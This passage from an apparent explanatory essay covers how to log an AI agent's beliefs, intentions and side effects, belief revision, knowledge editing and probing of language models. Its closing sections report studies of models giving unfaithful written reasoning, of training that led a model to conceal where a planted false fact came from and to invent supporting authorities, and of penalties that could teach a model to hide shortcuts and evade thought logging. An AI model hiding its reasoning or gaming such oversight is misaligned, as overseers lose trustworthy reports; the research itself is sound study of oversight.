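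After adopting a rule, COMPOSER discards its figures for the other candidates, because the new rule may have changed how much they would save. In Gratch and DeJong's tests, it outperformed the four other methods on all three sets of problems. On one set, it adopted no rules. PRODIGY's test and another method had previously kept rules that slowed the planner on those problems, so the best choice was to store nothing.

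An observer could choose log entries in a similar way. The observer would write down what each candidate entry predicts, let the agent act without interference, and add the entry that most improves the predictions. The remaining candidates' scores would then reset to zero. This method avoids a separate run for every candidate and gives no credit for repeating what the log already contains. The observer would still need rules about interest and difficulty to draw up the list of candidates.

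### Nine beliefs implied by the chess log

The table below applies the criteria to nine beliefs implied by the chess log combined with the rules of chess and the current position. Suppose the program has just worked out that no enemy piece can capture on f8, that the enemy knight is pinned, and that Qf8 would bring its queen nearer the enemy king. It looks only eight moves ahead and has no concept of a muon. It values a draw at 0.5, and its opponent has not offered one.

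The columns ask:

- **Active:** Is the program making this judgment now?
- **Changes the move:** Would removing the belief stop the program from playing Qf8?
- **Query:** Does the belief match a search for everything implied about the square f8?
- **Not junk:** Would settling the question serve the program's interest in winning?
- **Feasible:** Could the program derive the belief in the time it has?
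- **Worth storing:** Is its utility positive under Minton's formula? The belief about captures on f8 has the figures of result A, and the one about the knight has those of result B.

| Implied belief | Active | Changes the move | Query | Not junk | Feasible | Worth storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If I move Qf8, I will not lose | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| If I do not win, I did not move Qf8 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
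| If I move Qf8, I will win or my king is on g1 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| If I move Qf8, I will win or muons are leptons | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No enemy piece can capture on f8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The enemy knight is pinned | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qf8 brings my queen nearer the enemy king | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| After Qf8, I can force checkmate within twelve moves | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if found |
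| If my opponent offers a draw now, I should refuse | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The table has no column for predictive gain because every entry would be "no". Line 3 of the log already gives the next move, so none of the nine implied beliefs makes that move easier to predict.

Only the belief about captures on f8 passes every test in the table. The belief about the queen and the enemy king fails the second test because its effect is small, although a dozen beliefs like it might together decide the move. The checkmate would be very useful to the program, but the program has not found it. Recording it as a belief would lead readers to wrongly expect perfect play for the next twelve moves.

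The belief about the draw resembles the loan model's hidden bias. It has no effect on the current move, but it would decide what the program did if the opponent offered a draw. A search for beliefs about draws would find it, but not a search for beliefs about f8. The rules about junk and feasibility both keep it. Together, the two rules reduce the nine beliefs to six, one of which, "If I do not win, I did not move Qf8", only restates line 2.

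## Which consequences of a goal or commitment to record

Recording an unnecessary "or" belief makes a log longer, but the agent would usually agree with the belief. A consequence of a goal, however, may be something the agent doesn't want. Suppose Cynthia intends to get a tooth filled and is certain that the filling will hurt. If she believes she will have the filling, she should also believe she will be in pain. But she doesn't intend to be in pain, and recording pain as one of her intentions might lead readers to expect her to refuse an anesthetic.

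The dentist example comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), who tried in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* to explain how an agent can avoid intending all the side effects it foresees. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool call this the side-effect or "package deal" problem.

A rational agent intends the steps it believes are necessary to achieve its goal and within its control, but it need not intend everything it expects to follow. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, describe Barry, who is certain that he can't cook a feast without first stopping at the grocery store. It would be irrational for him to intend to cook the feast but not to stop at the store. Carol intends to get drunk and foresees a hangover, but she can be rational without intending the hangover.

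An agent may not intend even a strict logical consequence of something it intends. If the police arrest whoever committed the murder, it follows that there was a murder. Beddor and Goldstein point out that the police intend the arrest but don't intend there to have been a murder, because they have no control over that.

### Bratman's three tests

Bratman's best-known example compares two bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases from Jonathan Bennett. Terror Bomber intends to kill children so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. Strategic Bomber intends to destroy a munitions factory, and knows the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots expect the children to die, so a log of their beliefs might not distinguish them.

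In his 1987 book on intention, Bratman distinguished them by three things that an intention does:

1. It sets a problem for further planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they are at school. Strategic Bomber doesn't.
2. It rules out conflicting plans. Suppose a troop movement would help the war effort but would also frighten the enemy into evacuating the school. Terror Bomber can't order it without giving up his plan, but Strategic Bomber can.
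3. It makes the agent track success. If the factory burns down and the children survive, Strategic Bomber has finished. Terror Bomber has failed and has a reason to try again.

Bratman (1984) gives a gentler example in *Two Faces of Intention*, of a marathon runner who intends to reach the track by 9 a.m. and expects the race to wear down his sneakers. He thinks about how to get to the track but not about how to wear down the sneakers, and he doesn't check their condition as he runs.

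The second test comes from Bratman's view that people make plans to coordinate their activities. A plan can do this only if they could carry out all of it were their beliefs about the world true. Desires have no such restriction. Someone may want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

So an observer can't always infer an intention from an action. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and he knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He tries for both because this improves his chances of hitting one, and he intentionally hits target 1. But if he intended to hit target 1, he would also intend to hit target 2, since he is trying equally hard for each, and the two intentions would conflict with his knowledge that he can't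 hit both. His strategy is sensible, so Bratman concludes that he intends something weaker, such as to try for each target.

The runner may also wear down his sneakers intentionally without intending to wear them down, for instance if they are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs. According to Bratman, this is because we call actions intentional partly to decide who is responsible for them, and people are responsible for harm they foresee as well as harm they intend. An auditor would therefore want a log to include foreseen side effects, but not record them as goals.

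### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if

- it has the goal that *p* will eventually be true,
- it believes that *p* is not true now, and
- it will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

An agent intends an action, roughly, when it has a persistent goal of first believing that it is about to do the action and then doing it. An agent that does the action by accident therefore hasn't carried out its intention.

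Cohen and Levesque represent an agent's goals using possible futures. The agent chooses some of the futures it believes possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. Cynthia believes that every future in which she gets a filling includes pain. If she chooses only futures with a filling, they all include pain, so pain counts as one of her goals.

The third condition can prevent this goal from being persistent. Suppose Cynthia reads about a new anesthetic on the way to the dentist and stops expecting pain. She then drops the goal of being in pain, although she doesn't believe that the pain has happened or that it never will happen. So she never had a persistent goal of being in pain, and never intended the pain.

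This works only if Cynthia changes her mind about the pain. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that an agent who always expects the side effect will still count as intending it. The definition also makes what Cynthia intends on Monday depend on what she reads on Tuesday, so an observer writing the log on Monday can't know whether to include the pain. And because an agent's goals include everything it believes inevitable, someone who expects at night that the sun will rise would have a persistent goal that it rise.

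The second condition causes a different problem. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) discusses objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, one of which is that the theory doesn't allow an agent to intend to repeat an action it has just completed. If Cynthia has just taken a painkiller, "I have taken a painkiller" is true, so it can't be the object of a persistent goal, even if she means to take another. Creel revises the theory to meet Singh's objections. A log can avoid this problem by specifying the occurrence, such as "a second tablet by noon".

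### Conditions relating beliefs, goals and intentions

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude and control side effects through the worlds that represent each attitude. These worlds branch, and each branch represents something the agent could choose to do. For every world the agent believes possible, there must be a goal world that contains some or all of its branches. For every goal world, there must be an intention world that narrows the choice further. The agent must therefore believe its goals are achievable.

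They also allow goal worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible. The table shows how one such world changes the result for Cynthia. For simplicity, each row gives a single course of events.

| Course of events | Does Cynthia believe it possible? | Can it represent her goal under Cohen and Levesque? | Can it under Rao and Georgeff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling, with pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
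| Filling, without pain | No | No | Yes |
| No filling, no pain | Yes | No, because it lacks the filling | No, because it lacks the filling |

Under Rao and Georgeff's conditions, the first two rows can both represent her goal. The filling is true in both, but the pain is true in only one, so pain is not a goal, however firmly and permanently she expects it.

But the same freedom means that the logic doesn't require Cynthia to intend the steps she believes are necessary for her goal. She believes that she can't get a filling without seeing a dentist. If her goal worlds can include a filling without pain, they can also include a filling without a dentist, and she would then not intend to see one. Beddor and Goldstein describe this as a dilemma for possible-worlds theories in general. If an agent's intentions have to stay within the worlds it believes possible, Carol intends her hangover. If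 they only have to be consistent with its beliefs, she doesn't have to intend to buy any alcohol.

Logical consequences also get through, because each store in Rao and Georgeff's idealized design is logically closed. For intentions, the rule is

INTEND(*p*) ∧ INTEND(*p* → *q*) → INTEND(*q*),

and the agent also intends every logical truth, such as that muons either are or are not leptons. Rao and Georgeff suggest that a weaker logic could partly relieve this.

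Beddor and Goldstein avoid the dilemma by adding a list of the options that the agent is deciding between. An agent intends something only if it is true in every world that fits the agent's intentions and amounts to choosing one or more of the options. Carol's list has four options: buy alcohol and drink it, buy it and not drink, drink without buying, or do neither. No combination of these amounts to having a hangover, so she doesn't intend to have one. Beddor and Goldstein also require the list to cover every step she believes is necessary for an action already on it, which is why the list includes buying.

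Beddor and Goldstein's theory has more trouble with a drinker who thinks about the hangover before deciding to drink anyway. If everything she considers goes on the list, the hangover does too. They suggest including only what she believes will help satisfy her desires overall, but don't commit to this criterion.

### Ross's letter

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a problem with applying ordinary logic to commands. "The letter is posted" entails "the letter is posted or burned". If commands followed the same pattern, "Post the letter" would entail "Post the letter or burn it", and someone who burned the letter would have obeyed the second command.

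This pattern wastes space when applied to beliefs but does little damage. It is riskier with goals, because an agent may look for the easiest way to satisfy a recorded goal. If Cynthia's household robot acts from a log with the entry "Goal: the letter is posted or burned", it may burn the letter to avoid walking to the mailbox.

One defense of the inference is that anyone who posts the letter also makes it true that the letter is posted or burned. On this view, the weaker goal sounds wrong only because we assume that a statement of a goal includes everything that matters. That may be right about English, but readers of a log will make the same assumption. Bratman's second test also counts against the weaker entry, because an intention to post or burn the letter would leave open the option of burning it, which Cynthia's intention to post it rules out.

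Rao and Georgeff's logic includes the weaker intention to post the letter or burn it, because it includes every logical consequence. Beddor and Goldstein's theory excludes this intention if Cynthia has never thought of burning the letter. But if burning it was one of her options and she rejected it, "post it or burn it" amounts to choosing among her options, so she intends it under the theory. The log would still need a rule against adding "or" to goals.

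Leaving out a detail of a desire can be just as misleading. In an example that Beddor and Goldstein take from earlier work, Nicholas wants a free trip on a private jet but doesn't want to pay for one. Suppose he values a free trip at 10, a paid trip at −20 and no trip at 0. If he thinks only one in ten of the trips he might take would be free, the expected value of a trip is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. "Nicholas wants a free trip" is then true, but dropping the word "free" makes it false.

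Intentions differ from desires in this respect. If Nicholas intends to take a free trip, he intends to take a trip, and someone who intends to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix intends to ski at Zermatt. A program can therefore record each part of an intended conjunction as a separate intention, but it should not do the same with a desire.

### Commitments made in dialogue

Someone who makes a claim in a conversation takes on a commitment to defend it or withdraw it. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin modeled this by giving each speaker a commitment store. A statement enters the store when the speaker asserts it or accepts it from someone else, and leaves when the speaker retracts it. The store can include statements the speaker doesn't believe, and it need not include everything that follows from them.

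Hamblin's store is easy to keep because anyone who heard the conversation can check it. But it leaves out commitments that nobody has stated. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe called these "dark-side" commitments and thought that one purpose of discussion is to make them explicit. For example, someone may oppose one tax after another without saying that all taxation is wrong. A critic may suggest that this is their position, and they can then accept it or explain which taxes they would support. Until they answer, a log should mark the general claim as inferred.

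Robert Brandom holds in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that asserting a claim commits the speaker to its consequences, including those the speaker has not noticed. This rule is much more plausible for commitments than for beliefs. A student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but doubts the four-squares theorem does not believe the theorem. Yet a student who is shown a proof has to accept the theorem or give up something else. Brandom's rule describes what others may hold a speaker to, so it doesn't predict that the student will stop looking for a counterexample.

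For Brandom, each listener keeps score of what a speaker is committed to, and may use their own beliefs to work this out. If Cynthia says the beer is in the fridge, a guest who knows the fridge is broken may conclude that she is committed to the beer being warm. Cynthia, who thinks the fridge is working, would not acknowledge this. The log should therefore separate what she acknowledged from what follows from it, and name any premise that came from someone else.

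Commitments to act do not extend to their consequences in the same way. When Shoham's airline agent promises Smith a boarding pass, it foresees that another passenger may have to take a later flight, but it has not promised Smith that this will happen. If a seat opens up for the other passenger as well, the agent can offer it without breaking its promise.

### Labeling ends, means and side effects

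A log can avoid most of these mistakes by giving each outcome or action in a plan one of three labels.

- **End:** what the agent is trying to achieve, and would try to achieve another way if the plan failed.
- **Chosen means:** a step the agent has adopted, with a link to the end it serves.
- **Foreseen side effect:** something the agent expects the plan to cause but is not trying to bring about.

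The program records a plan's side effect as a belief linked to the plan, so the rules for choosing implied beliefs apply to it. The program may derive further beliefs from the side effect, but should not derive goals from it. It also should not derive a new end or means "P or Q" from an existing end or means P.

The log should record a necessary step as a chosen means only once the agent has adopted it. Barry ought to intend to stop at the grocery store, but he may not have reasoned that far yet, or he may be irrational. Labeling the step "necessary, not yet adopted" would show readers a gap in his plan that recording the intention anyway would hide.

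Now suppose Cynthia has an appointment for her filling at 9:00 on Tuesday. The table applies Bratman's tests to six parts of her plan.

| Item | Does she plan how to bring it about? | Does she reject plans that would prevent it? | Would she try again if it didn't happen? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the filling | Yes | Yes | Yes | End |
| She reaches the dentist by 9:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Means to the filling |
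| She takes a painkiller beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Means to limiting the pain |
| The filling hurts | No | No | No | Side effect |
| She misses a 9:30 meeting | No | No | No | Side effect |
| The dentist drills out the decay | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The pain does lead Cynthia to plan, but she plans to reduce it. Rao and Georgeff make the same point about their own agent, which can take its belief about the pain into account and bring a strong painkiller. If the log left out the pain because it wasn't a goal, readers would not know why she took the tablet. The log also needs a separate entry for "limiting the pain" as an end.

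Whether a goal should be logged as an end or a means depends on how far back the log follows the agent's reasons. If Cynthia wants the filling only to stop an ache, the filling is a means, and she would cancel the appointment if the ache turned out to come from her gum. An observer who knows this should add "stop the ache" as the end and relabel the filling as a means.

### Where means and side effects are hard to tell apart

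The drilling is part of getting a filling, and Cynthia leaves it to the dentist. In a similar case from Bratman, a basketball player intends to take a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. Bratman thinks a skilled player need not intend the stop, because his plans aren't that detailed. This conflicts with the principle that a rational agent intends every necessary step within its control. A practical log records steps at the level of detail at which the agent plans, so it may need an entry for the left foot when the player is a beginner but not when he is an expert.

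An agent can also track an outcome it doesn't intend. Bratman notes that the runner might watch his sneakers wear down to estimate how far he has run, without intending to wear them down. Cynthia may likewise pay close attention to the pain so that she can ask the dentist to stop. Ignoring an outcome is evidence that the agent doesn't intend it, but paying attention to it is much weaker evidence that the agent does.

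A welcome side effect is even harder to distinguish from an end. If Cynthia dreads the 9:30 meeting, she may be glad that the appointment clashes with it. She will behave the same way on Tuesday morning whether missing the meeting is a bonus or the reason she chose that time. But if her boss moved the meeting to Wednesday and she then moved her appointment to Wednesday too, the observer should relabel missing the meeting as an end.

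The tests can also disagree. Bennett argued in 1980 that Terror Bomber only needs the enemy to believe that the children are dead until the war is over. If the children survived in hiding and the enemy surrendered, Terror Bomber would have no reason to try again. Their deaths would fail the third test, although they pass the first because he plans how to kill them. An observer can label the killing as a means because Terror Bomber's planning is about killing, and record separately that the plan would also succeed if the enemy falsely believed the children were dead.

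The labels also leave out why an agent chose one means over another. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci argues that the usual story leaves out too much about the two pilots' minds. If they have the same beliefs about what each kind of bombing would achieve, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children. A useful log would include each pilot's causal beliefs. If Terror Bomber's log included the belief that destroying the factory would not be enough to win, readers would have some reason to expect him to change his target if he learned otherwise.

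## Correcting the log and testing it

A log kept over time has to change when the agent changes its mind. Deleting one entry is easy, but the agent may have inferred other beliefs from it, and the wording of the entries affects which ones remain after the revision.

### Giving up a belief

Suppose Cynthia believes that the fridge is on (*p*) and that there are four beers in it (*q*). A log can record this as two entries, *p* and *q*, or as the single entry "*p* and *q*". The same propositions follow either way. Cynthia then learns that the hum she heard came from a neighbor's fridge. She stops believing *p* but doesn't conclude that her own fridge is off.

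Logicians call this contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard method, which is to find the largest parts of the original set that do not imply the unwanted sentence. In the two-entry log, the largest such part is *q*, so Cynthia still believes that there are four beers. In the one-entry log, the single entry implies *p*, so only the empty set qualifies, and Cynthia loses her belief about the beers because the log joined it to *p* with "and".

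Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant theory of belief change in 1985. It avoids this problem by working with closed sets, which contain everything that follows from them, so wording makes no difference. But closed sets bring back too much when an agent gives up a belief and later regains it. Under a principle called Recovery, the agent also regains everything it lost with that belief.

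In the encyclopedia's example, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but under Recovery the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter also return.

This happens because the closed set keeps the sentence "she had a son if and only if she had a daughter", which it included because the reader believed that she had both. Contraction leaves this sentence in because it doesn't imply that she had a child. When "she had a son or a daughter" is added back, the two sentences together imply that she had both. A belief base with separate entries for the son and the daughter avoids this problem, because contraction removes both entries and the later news adds only that she had a child.

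*In defense of base contraction* (Hansson, 1992) argued that the most important advantage of bases that are not closed is that they can handle repeated changes. This ability matters for a log, which may have to record thousands of changes. The log's keeper should therefore write beliefs as separate entries unless the agent would give them up together.

Sometimes the agent also has to choose which belief to give up. Suppose Cynthia believes that the fridge is on, and that if the fridge is on, the beer is cold. She then picks up a bottle and finds it warm. She can keep either of her beliefs but not both. Gärdenfors proposed keeping the belief that is more "entrenched", meaning more useful for inquiry and decisions, and preferring general laws to single facts. Cynthia would then keep the conditional, add that the beer is warm, and conclude that the fridge is off. If she had no preference, the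 standard method would keep only what the two options have in common, and she would lose both beliefs. (BeliefBank makes a similar choice by comparing confidences and penalties.)

### Reason maintenance

Contraction determines which sets of beliefs are acceptable after a change, but a program also needs a quick way to find the conclusions that depended on the old belief. Reason maintenance, also called truth maintenance, does this by storing the agent's reasons for each belief. Doyle built an early system of this kind in 1979 and describes these records as a way to trace the consequences of a change.

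Here is a log of this kind for Cynthia.

| Entry | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fridge is on | She heard it humming |
| 2 | If the fridge is on, the beer is cold | Experience |
| 3 | The beer is cold | Entries 1 and 2 |
| 4 | If the beer is cold, the guests will drink it | Experience |
| 5 | The guests will drink the beer | Entries 3 and 4 |
| 6 | There are four beers | She counted them |

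When Cynthia learns that the hum came from next door, the program works through the log as follows.

1. It marks entry 1 as no longer believed.
2. It looks for beliefs that depend on entry 1 and finds entry 3. Entry 3 has no other reason, so the program marks it too.
3. It looks for beliefs that depend on entry 3, finds entry 5 and marks it for the same reason.
4. It finds nothing that depends on entry 5, so it stops. Entries 2, 4 and 6 remain.

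The program marks the entries instead of deleting them, because Cynthia may change her mind again. If the hum turns out to have come from her fridge after all, the program can restore entries 1, 3 and 5 without repeating any reasoning. If she had also felt a cold bottle, entry 3 would have had a second reason, so entries 3 and 5 would have stayed.

The program must also check for beliefs that are supported only by one another. Suppose Cynthia had recorded "the beer is cold" as a further reason for "the fridge is on". After she lost the evidence of the hum, each belief would still have the other as a reason, and a program without this check would keep both.

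*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) divides the work between a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system, which records them. De Kleer's version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. If Cynthia has felt a cold bottle, the label for "the beer is cold" contains two sets, one with entries 1 and 2 and the other with the cold bottle. To retract entry 1, the program ignores every set that includes it and checks whether any other sets remain. It can also answer questions such as "what would she believe if she had never heard the hum?" without changing the log.

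These labels can become very long. If a conclusion requires ten facts, and each fact has two independent sources, 2^10 = 1,024 sets of sources support the conclusion. A designer may prefer to store only the immediate reasons and trace them when necessary.

Doyle points out that such records are useful for more than beliefs. If Cynthia wants a filling only because her tooth aches, the log can record the ache as the reason for her dental appointment. When she learns that the ache comes from her gum, the program can mark the appointment for cancellation. This is reliable for an agent that acts from the log. In an observer's log, the recorded reasons are claims about the agent, and a wrong one could make the program drop a belief the agent still holds.

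### Changing one fact in a language model

Language models have no such list of reasons. Researchers can change a fact in a model's weights, but other facts that depend on it may not change. If they change Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami, for example, the model's answer about which league he plays in should change too.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes "ripple effects" and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. In one test, they edited a model so that the musician Prince had a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then list Prince as Carminowe's sibling, but its answer about Prince's mother should not change. They counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

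The editing methods tested averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. After edits with one method, ROME, the model GPT-J produced the right logical consequences 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects appear in more of the facts a model has learned, so more of those facts need to change. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than editing the weights.

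Later editing methods still missed many consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 edits to popular subjects in which AlphaEdit, a more recent method, always recognized the subject under another name but drew the right logical consequences only 21% of the time. AlphaEdit scored zero on questions that referred to the edited subject indirectly, as in "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records". The method *SUIT* proposes scored 25.7% on logical consequences and also scored zero on the indirect questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) improved ROME by writing the same fact into several layers, which raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, from about 16% to about 32%.

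*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to say that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It answers correctly when asked for her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it may still name her old country's. The edited models failed to combine the two facts, even though they recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time and the original models knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. The table shows accuracy on 213 such questions, which the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

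| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning exercises | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Shi found that the model starts to process "her country" in its early to middle layers, and that after ordinary fine-tuning the activation there still resembles the one for the old country. Replacing it with the original model's activation for "Japan", the new country, raised the accuracy of the edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the activation for the old country or for an unrelated country gave at most 20%. Shi's method therefore trains the activation for "her country" to match the activation for the new country's name.

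This is a problem for any log that stores a few beliefs and derives the rest. Given the entries "she is a citizen of Japan" and "the head of state of Japan is the emperor", a program would derive that her head of state is the emperor. For models edited by ordinary fine-tuning, such a conclusion would match the model's immediate answer only about three times in ten. Even for unedited facts, it would match about half the time. The log can still correctly state what the model's beliefs imply, but it shouldn't present those implications as answers the model will give.

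An edit can also damage beliefs that it should leave alone. Before editing, Qwen2.5 correctly answered some questions about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. It still answered only 42% of these correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 66% after Shi's method. An observer who changes one fact therefore has to check other entries too.

### Making a model act on a new fact

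Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief: stating it in the prompt, editing the model's weights with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the belief was true. One of the 24 false beliefs was that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They checked whether the model used this belief when writing software for a smart oven, giving advice on bakery safety or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

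AlphaEdit did badly on such tasks. Prompted models did well, but often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents used the claim and usually defended it in an argument, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

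Training on documents probably works partly because the documents describe some of a claim's consequences, so the model doesn't have to infer them all. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a long description of a world in which the claim was true, including its potential implications.

It also takes a separate training run for each set of beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They measured how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, this rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model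 gave them up more easily under pressure than a model trained on documents about one fact. If the method also works on other facts, designers could use it to make an agent act on its log, since they could change a belief by editing the prompt.

### Four standards for beliefs read from a network

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for deciding whether a method has found beliefs in a network. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

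Accuracy means that the beliefs a method finds should mostly be true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In earlier work, they tested probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some of the probes had trained on other sentences with "not". The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

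An auditor should apply this standard only to questions with well-known answers. The loan model's belief that people from a certain town don't repay their loans may be false, but leaving it out would make the log worse.

Coherence means that the beliefs should be roughly consistent and should not change when someone rewords a sentence. The method should also work on sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". An observer can test coherence without knowing which beliefs are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a log that gave a credence of 0.9 to both "even" and "odd" would be suspicious. Coherence alone doesn't show that a method has found the model's beliefs, because it might have found what most Westerners believe instead, which may be about as coherent. An observer could also make any log coherent by deleting contradictions, even if the agent holds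 contradictory beliefs.

Uniformity means that the same method should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Without it, we can learn little from a probe tested on geography about what a model believes about a job applicant, where we may have no known answers to check against. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. The direction that separates true from false in a network's activations can differ even between statements about cities that contain "not" and those that don't.

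Use, which is much like Millière and Buckner's use condition, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and offers it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It should choose the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it then chooses the newspaper, the switch is evidence that it was using the belief.

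Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, but anyone who keeps a dated log has to answer that question. If an entry keeps switching between "believes" and "does not believe" with no new evidence, either the model or the probe may be unstable. To help tell which, the observer could train a second probe on different sentences. If both probes switch at the same times, the model is more likely the cause.

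### Testing the log against behavior

A log can meet all four standards and still leave out what its readers need. One way to check is to have two people predict what the agent will do, one given the task and the log, the other only the task. Suppose the first person gives a 0.8 chance to what the agent then does, and the second gives it 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25, so the log helped on this occasion. The tasks should differ from those the observer used to write the log. For example, if the log records that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F, a reader should be able to predict the oven software the model writes as well as its answer to a direct question.

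This test also shows where an entry needs a qualification. The entry "Believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" correctly predicts how Slocum and colleagues' model solves physics problems, but not how it criticizes a text about gravity. It would be more useful to record that the model applies the law when solving problems but rejects it when asked to look for errors.

To find out whether the agent uses an entry, we can change the entry and see whether the agent behaves differently. This is straightforward for an agent that writes its own log. For example, Murphy's forecasting agent kept a probability of 0.65 in its log for several steps. We could change it to 0.10 and rerun the remaining steps. If the final forecasts stayed the same on average, the agent would be writing down the number without relying on it.

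With an observer's log, we have to change the activation that the entry describes, and we need comparisons to show that the change in content caused the effect. In Shi's experiment, inserting the new country helped, but inserting an unrelated country did not. In models trained with Shi's method, putting the old country back cut accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%.

The observer should also ask about beliefs that the log might imply but doesn't list. A program can check whether each one follows from the entries, and the observer can check whether the agent agrees with it and acts on it. If a belief follows but the agent doesn't act on it, the log makes the agent look like a better reasoner than it is. If the agent acts on a belief that doesn't follow, the log is missing an entry.

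An auditor can't check every implied belief, but can check a random sample of those left out of the log. If 1% of them would have changed a reader's predictions, a sample of 300 would include at least one such belief about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. An auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. But most implied beliefs are trivial, and a dangerous one could easily be much rarer than that, so the auditor should also choose some beliefs to check by how much harm they could cause.

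### How written reasoning can mislead

Copying a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to fill a log, but that reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning often gave false explanations for their answers. If a log copied those explanations, a reason maintenance program would follow the wrong links when a belief changed.

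Training can make this worse. When Sutradhar and Roger's original model went along with a fact from the prompt, it nearly always said that the fact came from there. After fine-tuning on documents, the model mentioned the prompt less often. A second training stage, which rewarded it for using the fact without naming the source even in its written reasoning, reduced the mentions further. In some answers, the fine-tuned model stated the false fact as established knowledge, made up supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as out of date. An observer who logged the model's stated reasons would record those authorities instead of the prompt.

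Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward also made their measure harder to trust, because a model can learn to score well on a test of belief without holding the belief. They therefore checked the model's activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were far more prominent in the original model than in the trained model when each read a false fact. This suggests that the trained model was not privately rejecting the fact, though a lack of such words is weaker evidence than a direct sign of belief.

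A penalty could have a similar effect. Suppose developers penalize a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts it still takes. Anyone who relied on a log copied from its reasoning would wrongly think its behavior had improved.

The same could happen to any log that developers use as a training target. If they reward a model whenever its log contains no bad goals, they may get a model with better goals, or one whose bad goals no longer show up in the log. They can reduce this risk by keeping at least one way of reading the model out of training and comparing its results with the log.

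Models can also answer correctly without writing out their reasoning, as Shi's unedited models did on about half of the two-step questions. An observer then needs to examine a model's activations or test its behavior. Chalmers adds that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging, so a log with no bad goals is not enough to show that a system is safe.

### Privacy

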